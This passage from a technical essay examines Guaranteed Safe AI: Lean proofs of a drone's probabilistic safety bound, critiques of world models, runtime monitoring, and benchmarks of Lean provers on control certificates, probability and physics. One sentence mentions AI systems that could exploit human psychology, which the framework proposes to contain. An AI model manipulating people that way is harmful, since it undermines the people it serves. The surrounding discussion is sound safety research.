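    (h₁ : Integrable (fun w => w) P)
    (h₂ : Integrable (fun w => w ^ 2) P)
    (mean : ∫ w, w ∂P = 0)
    (var : ∫ w, w ^ 2 ∂P = 1 / 100) (x : ℝ) :
    ∫ w, (9 / 10 * x + w) ^ 2 / 100 ∂P
      ≤ x ^ 2 / 100 + 1 / 10000 := by
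  sorry
```

`IsProbabilityMeasure P` requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The proof expands the square, splits the integral into three parts and substitutes the mean and variance. The remaining inequality is easier than most contest problems, but the earlier steps depend on Mathlib's lemmas about integrals.

The general theorem applies to any system whose next state depends only on its present state:

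```lean
variable {X : Type*} [MeasurableSpace X]

open Classical in
noncomputable def hit (κ : Kernel X X) (U : Set X) :
    ℕ → X → ℝ≥0∞
  | 0, x => if x ∈ U then 1 else 0
  | n + 1, x =>
    if x ∈ U then 1 else ∫⁻ y, hit κ U n y ∂(κ x)

theorem hit_le (κ : Kernel X X) [IsMarkovKernel κ]
    (U : Set X) (V : X → ℝ≥0∞) (c : ℝ≥0∞)
    (h_unsafe : ∀ x ∈ U, 1 ≤ V x)
    (h_drift : ∀ x ∉ U, ∫⁻ y, V y ∂(κ x) ≤ V x + c) :
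    ∀ n x, hit κ U n x ≤ V x + n * c := by
  sorry
```

`κ x` is the distribution of the next state when the present state is x, and `IsMarkovKernel` requires it to be a proper probability distribution for every x. `U` is the set of unsafe states. `hit` corresponds to pₙ(x), so the proof would follow the same induction. A careful user would also want a proof that `hit` equals the probability of reaching `U` along a random path, because `hit_le` is only about `hit` as defined here.

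The choice of integral matters because `∫⁻` can be infinite, whereas Mathlib's ordinary integral `∫` is 0 when a function can't be integrated. If the gusts had infinite variance, the expected value of V would be infinite, but the ordinary integral would give 0, and V would seem to satisfy its condition even with c = 0. A theorem that inferred a safety bound from this condition would be false, so nobody could prove it. But someone who proved only the condition in Lean, and took the rest from a textbook, could end up with a worthless guarantee.

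### When the model is wrong

Suppose the real wind blows steadily from one side and pushes the drone 1.2 metres every second. Starting from x = 1, the drone is more than 10 metres off course after 17 seconds. The proof of the 11% bound is still valid, because it covers only gusts with mean 0.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) raises the main objection to the framework, which is that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He argues that the best we can hope for is therefore a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short period. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults within the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the physical landing, or even about whether a defective transistor might stop the software.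 By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Dickson expects the problem to be worse for the most serious threats from AI, because most of them involve people or other living things. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. He argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, we would have to simulate an entire body for years, starting from detailed measurements of that body.

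Dickson also says that supporters of the framework expect to prove failure rates of 0%. In a comment on the essay, Martinez Suñe calls this inaccurate, since the specification can allow some probability of harm. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports Martinez Suñe, so a proved bound of 11% on the drone's probability of failure would count as a quantitative guarantee. The objection about models still stands, because a steady wind makes the 11% bound as wrong as a bound of 0%.

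### The framework authors' reply

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and give three answers.

They point out that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 for the drone, the probability that the model is ever wrong over 1,000 seconds is at most 9.5%, and adding this to the 11% gives a total of about 20%. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the model is wrong at some point could be as high as 63%, and the guarantee is nearly useless.

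The formula is correct, but the value of ε has to come from observation rather than proof. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves argue that observation is a weak basis for guarantees when conditions may change. Their approach therefore moves the need for evidence from the AI system to the world model. That could still be an improvement, since engineers could reuse a well-tested model of a power grid for many controllers.

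Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system needs a good understanding of the world to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. This argument is less convincing, because a system might predict people's behaviour well without anyone being able to write that knowledge down in a form that experts can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both easy to interpret and highly accurate.

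Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a regulator who wants to challenge an assumption, but it does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. For example, the limit |w| ≤ 0.5 covers every pattern of wind within that range without predicting any of them. For viruses, the post suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The author accepts that this test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

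That test is much easier than simulating a body, but it would still need reliable limits on how a huge number of proteins interact. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology well enough for such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress. The test would also miss harms that don't depend on a virus entering cells.

A model can also be too cautious to support a safety proof. If all we know about the wind is that |w| ≤ 2, a drone that starts on course could be more than 10 metres off it after seven seconds, so no proof of safety exists. Seshia and colleagues describe the same problem for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may not be able to list everything that matters, and a model that allows for every possibility would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice. One critic,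 commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubts that anyone can build models both cautious enough to be sound and precise enough to be useful.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Part of the reply is to monitor the model's assumptions during use. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the system can check for itself. The drone can do this easily by calculating each gust as w = x′ − 0.9x. In the steady wind, it would measure a gust of 1.2 metres in the first second, well above the limit of 0.5. At that point it would be 2.1 metres off course, with 16 seconds left before it reached 10 metres. That might be long enough for a backup controller to land it.

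Monitoring would still be useful if the guarantee were real, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can warn that it no longer applies. The same critic calls monitoring an excellent idea but overlooks this in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. A monitor is less useful when the first sign of trouble is the disaster itself, as with a single gust of 11 metres.

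*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that relies heavily on a backup controller. The verifier only has to show that, a couple of steps ahead, the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe over a long period. But the backup needs its own guarantee, with its own assumptions about the world.

Shorter periods don't reduce the total risk by themselves. For a drone that starts at x = 1, the risk bound for a 100-second flight is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but the bounds for ten such flights add up to 0.2.

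*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the framework works best where the science is well understood and the outcome doesn't depend on what particular individuals do, as in managing power grids or supply chains. According to the post, the framework is not a promising way to make chatbots safe. A commenter asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, given that the dangers the post wants to contain include AI systems that exploit it. The framework's main answer is to keep such systems away from people and to release only outputs that the verifier has approved.

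## How existing tests bear on world-model obligations

There is no known test of a competition-trained Lean prover on Markov processes, control systems or safety certificates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but it used a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and covered only deterministic systems. Other researchers have tested competition-trained provers on related subjects, mainly optimization, probability and physics. These results allow only a rough guess about how such provers would do on world models.

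### Certificates for systems without randomness

The LLM2Cert benchmark has 105 dynamical systems, 80 of them from earlier papers. Some tasks ask for a barrier certificate, which shows that a system never enters an unsafe region. Others ask for a Lyapunov function, which never increases as the system moves and shows that the system stays near a resting point.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the certificate, along with a controller if the system needs one. Software then turns the certificate's conditions into separate proof obligations and sends most of them to SMT solvers. An SMT solver searches for a counterexample to a formula, and the condition holds if the solver proves that none exists. When the solvers can't settle an obligation within 30 seconds, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a Lean proof and revises it using Lean's error messages.

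One of the systems has two variables, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a controller and the certificate W = 1 − x₁² − x₂². W is positive in the starting region, negative in the unsafe region and zero on the unit circle between them. No trajectory can cross the circle outwards if W is increasing at every point on it. The rate of increase is

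2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1 and the first two terms add up to at least 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½. The last term is never negative. W therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

The SMT solvers proved the other three conditions but not this one. Only one solver could handle a cosine over an unbounded region, and it timed out. GPT-5.6 Sol's first two attempts failed because of a nonexistent lemma name and a mismatched argument. Lean accepted the third, in which `nlinarith` combined the same bounds.

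The full system verified 81 of the 105 systems. Cao and colleagues then took those 81 certificates and tried to verify them again with only one kind of tool:

| Certificates | SMT solvers alone | Lean alone |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial systems (41) | 41, in 2 seconds on average | 30, in 8.5 minutes |
| Other systems (40) | 18, in 8 seconds | 34, in 10.6 minutes |

Lean verified 21 certificates that the solvers could not, all for non-polynomial systems. The solvers verified 16 that Lean could not within 15 minutes per obligation, and neither tool verified the remaining one alone. The comparison leaves out the 24 systems for which the full system found no verified certificate, so it can't show how either tool would do on harder cases.

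Detailed error messages helped with proof repair here too. GPT-5.6 Sol's first Lean proof failed for 26 obligations in the main run. It repaired 1 of these proofs when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw output, and 21 when the software also sorted the errors and looked up similar lemma names.

### Solvers, reachability tools and learned certificates

SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations for those 81 certificates, or 85%. Anyone verifying a certificate should therefore try them before Lean. Doing so means trusting more software, because Cao and colleagues accept a solver's result without having Lean's kernel check it.

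Other tools train a neural network as the certificate and verify it afterwards. FOSSIL 2.0 uses an SMT solver to find counterexamples and trains the network on them. With 40 minutes per system, it verified 8 of the 49 benchmark systems it supports. Five of those 8 met the exact conditions, and the other 3 depended on a relaxation, such as ignoring a small region around the resting point. LLM2Cert verified 38 of the same 49. Alessandro Abate worked on both FOSSIL and LLM2Cert, so a careless setup probably doesn't explain the gap. Another method calculates bounds on a neural certificate over whole regions at once. It verified 4 of 8 systems, all under exact conditions, and LLM2Cert verified 7 of the 8.

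Learned certificates are still worth trying, since the older methods verified two systems that LLM2Cert did not. *BarrierBench* (2025) combined a language model with SMT solvers, and LLM2Cert later verified 8 of the 10 systems that *BarrierBench* left unsolved.

Most of these systems are small, and only 25 of the 105 have five or more variables. Cao and colleagues took 80 systems from the literature and added 25 others, which include 18 of the larger systems. LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 systems from the literature and 15 of the 25 added ones. A world model of a power grid could have thousands of variables.

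Reachability tools work without a certificate by calculating a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If the drone from the worked example starts within 1 metre of its course and the wind is at most half a metre per second, it must be within 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.4 metres after one second and within 1.76 metres after two. These limits rise towards 5 metres but never reach it. When many variables interact, the tool usually has to simplify the sets, and each simplification adds states that the system can't reach.

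A probabilistic model checker can directly calculate the chance of failure for a random system with finitely many states, but this is difficult when there are many states. Dividing the drone's sideways range of −10 to 10 metres into 10-centimetre cells gives 200 possible positions. Including its sideways speed, also in 200 steps, gives 40,000 states. Position and speed in all three dimensions would give 200⁶, or 64 trillion. We would also need to prove that the grid covers everything the original model allows.

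### Missing steps in optimization and probability

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of competition-trained provers on mathematics close to that of certificates. It turns short segments of human proofs from two Lean libraries about machine learning theory into 4,937 separate theorems. The facts available before a segment become the hypotheses, and the prover must derive what the segment established.

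One of the source theorems concerns gradient descent, which tries to minimize a function f by moving repeatedly from x to x′ = x − a∇f(x). Suppose the gradient ∇f changes by at most l times the distance moved, and la ≤ 1. Then

f(x′) ≤ f(x) − (a/2)‖∇f(x)‖²

The value of f can never increase, so f plays much the same role here as a Lyapunov function. The proof starts from a standard bound:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), x′ − x⟩ + (l/2)‖x′ − x‖²

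Substituting x′ − x = −a∇f(x) turns the right-hand side into f(x) + (la²/2 − a)‖∇f(x)‖². Since la ≤ 1, the factor in brackets is at most −a/2. Each of these steps is the kind of gap a prover must fill in FormalML.

With 32 attempts per theorem, small provers did as follows:

| System | Optimization | Probability | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 65.2% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B, without reasoning | 65.1% | 57.7% | 62.1% |
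| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 61.5% | 56.0% | 59.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 49.7% | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 7B | 47.1% | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B, with reasoning | 37.4% | 42.5% | 39.5% |
| Lean's automatic tactics combined | 51.5% | 44.6% | 48.7% |

(STP is a prover that invents conjectures and trains on its own proofs of them.)

These scores are far higher than those on whole theorems from research projects, mainly because the tasks are short. About 80% of the segments are a single line in the human proof. On five-line segments, STP's score fell to 33%, even with 128 attempts. The automatic tactics, which use no language model, matched Goedel-Prover-V2 and beat Kimina-Prover. With one attempt, the best prover reached 27%.

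DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did much worse when it reasoned before writing the proof, although this helps it with contest problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that provers trained for hard competitions overthink routine steps. They also describe some of the provers as overfitted to competitions, because the provers rank differently on miniF2F. However, the main results include no general models, so we can't tell whether a model without competition training would have done better.

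On the 1,547 theorems whose proofs cite specific lemmas, supplying those lemmas raised the success rate of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning from 58% to 72%. It still reached 66% when the correct lemmas were mixed with irrelevant ones in a list of 20. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover barely changed even when given only the correct lemmas. A verifier for world models would probably rely on a library of standard results about certificates, so how well a prover uses supplied lemmas could matter more than its overall score.

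### Physics and applied mathematics

Physics problems test whether a prover can work with definitions that describe the physical world. In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 such problems and PhysLib, a library of units and physical laws. In one problem, an object moves under constant acceleration, and the hypotheses equate its position, at²/2 + v₀t, with 3t² − 2t in suitable units. The prover has to show that a is 6 m/s² and v₀ is −2 m/s. The algebra is trivial, but the quantities have types such as `Length` and `Speed` instead of being real numbers.

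Each model made 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |

The provers did better than the general models without the PhysLib library, but two of the general models did much better than the provers with it. That suggests the small provers are poor at using an unfamiliar library. But Gemini and Claude are presumably much larger, so the difference could be due to size as well as training. None of the three general models solved any of the 34 hardest problems, while each prover solved one to three of them with PhysLib.

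Most of the recent evidence on applied mathematics concerns general models and agents. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 778 textbook exercises in optimization and numerical methods, which often come with their own definitions and algorithms. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest of the models without tools, at 19.7% with 32 attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 11.7% without tools and 44% as an agent with Lean's error messages and other tools.

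Two larger systems, M2F and Harmonic's Aristotle, had eight hours for each of 200 exercises. M2F solved 71.5% and Aristotle 62.5%. Long and colleagues found that more than two thirds of both systems' failures involved problems with splitting the proof into lemmas or keeping a long proof on track. Realistic certificates for many interacting variables may well need long proofs too.

### What Lean's libraries contain

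Mathlib already has discrete-time martingales and transition kernels, such as κ in the general certificate theorem. Proving the drone's 11% bound requires little more than kernels, integrals and an induction, but someone would still have to complete the Lean proofs.

Proofs about continuous-time systems need more supporting theory. A differential equation can have a solution for a short time but not for all time. For example, ẋ = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, report that Mathlib has no theorem guaranteeing solutions for all time. They say this currently prevents complete Lean proofs about the stability of fixed points of differential equations. Mathlib also lacks Carathéodory's existence theorem, which they need for systems driven by an outside input that may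 jump.

LLM2Cert avoids the first gap by assuming that every trajectory exists for all time and is unique. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that their certificate conditions imply stability or safety under that assumption, but someone has to justify the assumption for each real system.

The library that Doll and Shames are building includes a stability theorem that covers both discrete and continuous time. It also has a theorem for combining two components in a feedback loop, where each amplifies disturbances by at most a fixed factor. If the product of the two factors is below 1, the loop keeps disturbances bounded. For example, factors of 0.5 and 1.2 would qualify, since their product is 0.6.

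Modeling random motion in continuous time requires Brownian motion or a similar process. A separate Lean project is formalizing Brownian motion, and SorryDB found unfinished proofs there in January 2026. Models that use stochastic differential equations would need much more theory beyond that.

Even when the theory exists, it is easy to state a theorem about noise incorrectly. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, formalized a textbook lemma about recovering noise from measurements. Suppose the measurement is v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1), where e is the noise. The lemma recovers the noise as

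e(t) = v(t) + ½v(t − 1) + ¼v(t − 2) + …

But if e(t) is 2⁻ᵗ for every t, past and future, the measurements and the sum are all zero. The lemma holds with probability 1 but not for every sequence of noise, which the textbook doesn't mention. The researchers had to justify a change in the order of summation before Lean accepted it, but Lean did not find the counterexample. Mejari and colleagues wrote their Lean code with help from Claude Code and don't report how often it succeeded.

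### Matching the obligations to the evidence

Without direct measurements, estimates of how well competition-trained provers would handle each obligation must be based on how closely it resembles a task they have attempted. The matches below between obligations and tasks are inferences.

The final inequality of a certificate looks most like contest algebra. For the drone in random gusts, it reduces to 0.81x² ≤ x². Competition-trained provers would probably do well on simple cases, though DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did much worse on contest inequalities that had been altered even slightly. SMT solvers verified all 41 polynomial certificates in the LLM2Cert comparison within seconds, so a prover's skill at algebra would be most useful for inequalities with functions such as cosines, where SMT solvers often fail.

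Before reaching that inequality, a prover has to calculate an expected value. This resembles the probability steps in FormalML, where small provers filled between 42% and 60% of the gaps. A complete proof needs several such steps and also has to satisfy side conditions, such as that each function is integrable. We should therefore expect provers to score lower on the whole condition than on its separate steps.

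A realistic world model would also define its own states, actions and transitions. On TaoBench, performance dropped most on exercises with many local definitions. If world models cause similar trouble, a prover could fail before it reaches the algebra. Engineers could reduce this risk by having ordinary software write out the inequality, then proving once that it is equivalent to the original condition.

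None of the tests closely matches the task of proving that a simple model covers a more detailed one. That task involves unfamiliar definitions and requires finding the right relation between two sets of states, much like finding a loop invariant, so the results on program verification are probably the best guide. They apply more directly to the controller, which is itself a program. Competition-trained provers failed on at least three quarters of the tasks on small Lean programs, and even EasyProver left nearly half of its AEGIS theorems unresolved.

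The remaining obligations should be easier. Checking that a small table of probabilities is valid takes only exact arithmetic, and Mathlib already contains the rule for adding the probabilities of two failures. The general theorem about certificates is harder, but a person or an expensive agent could supply that one proof even if most provers fail.
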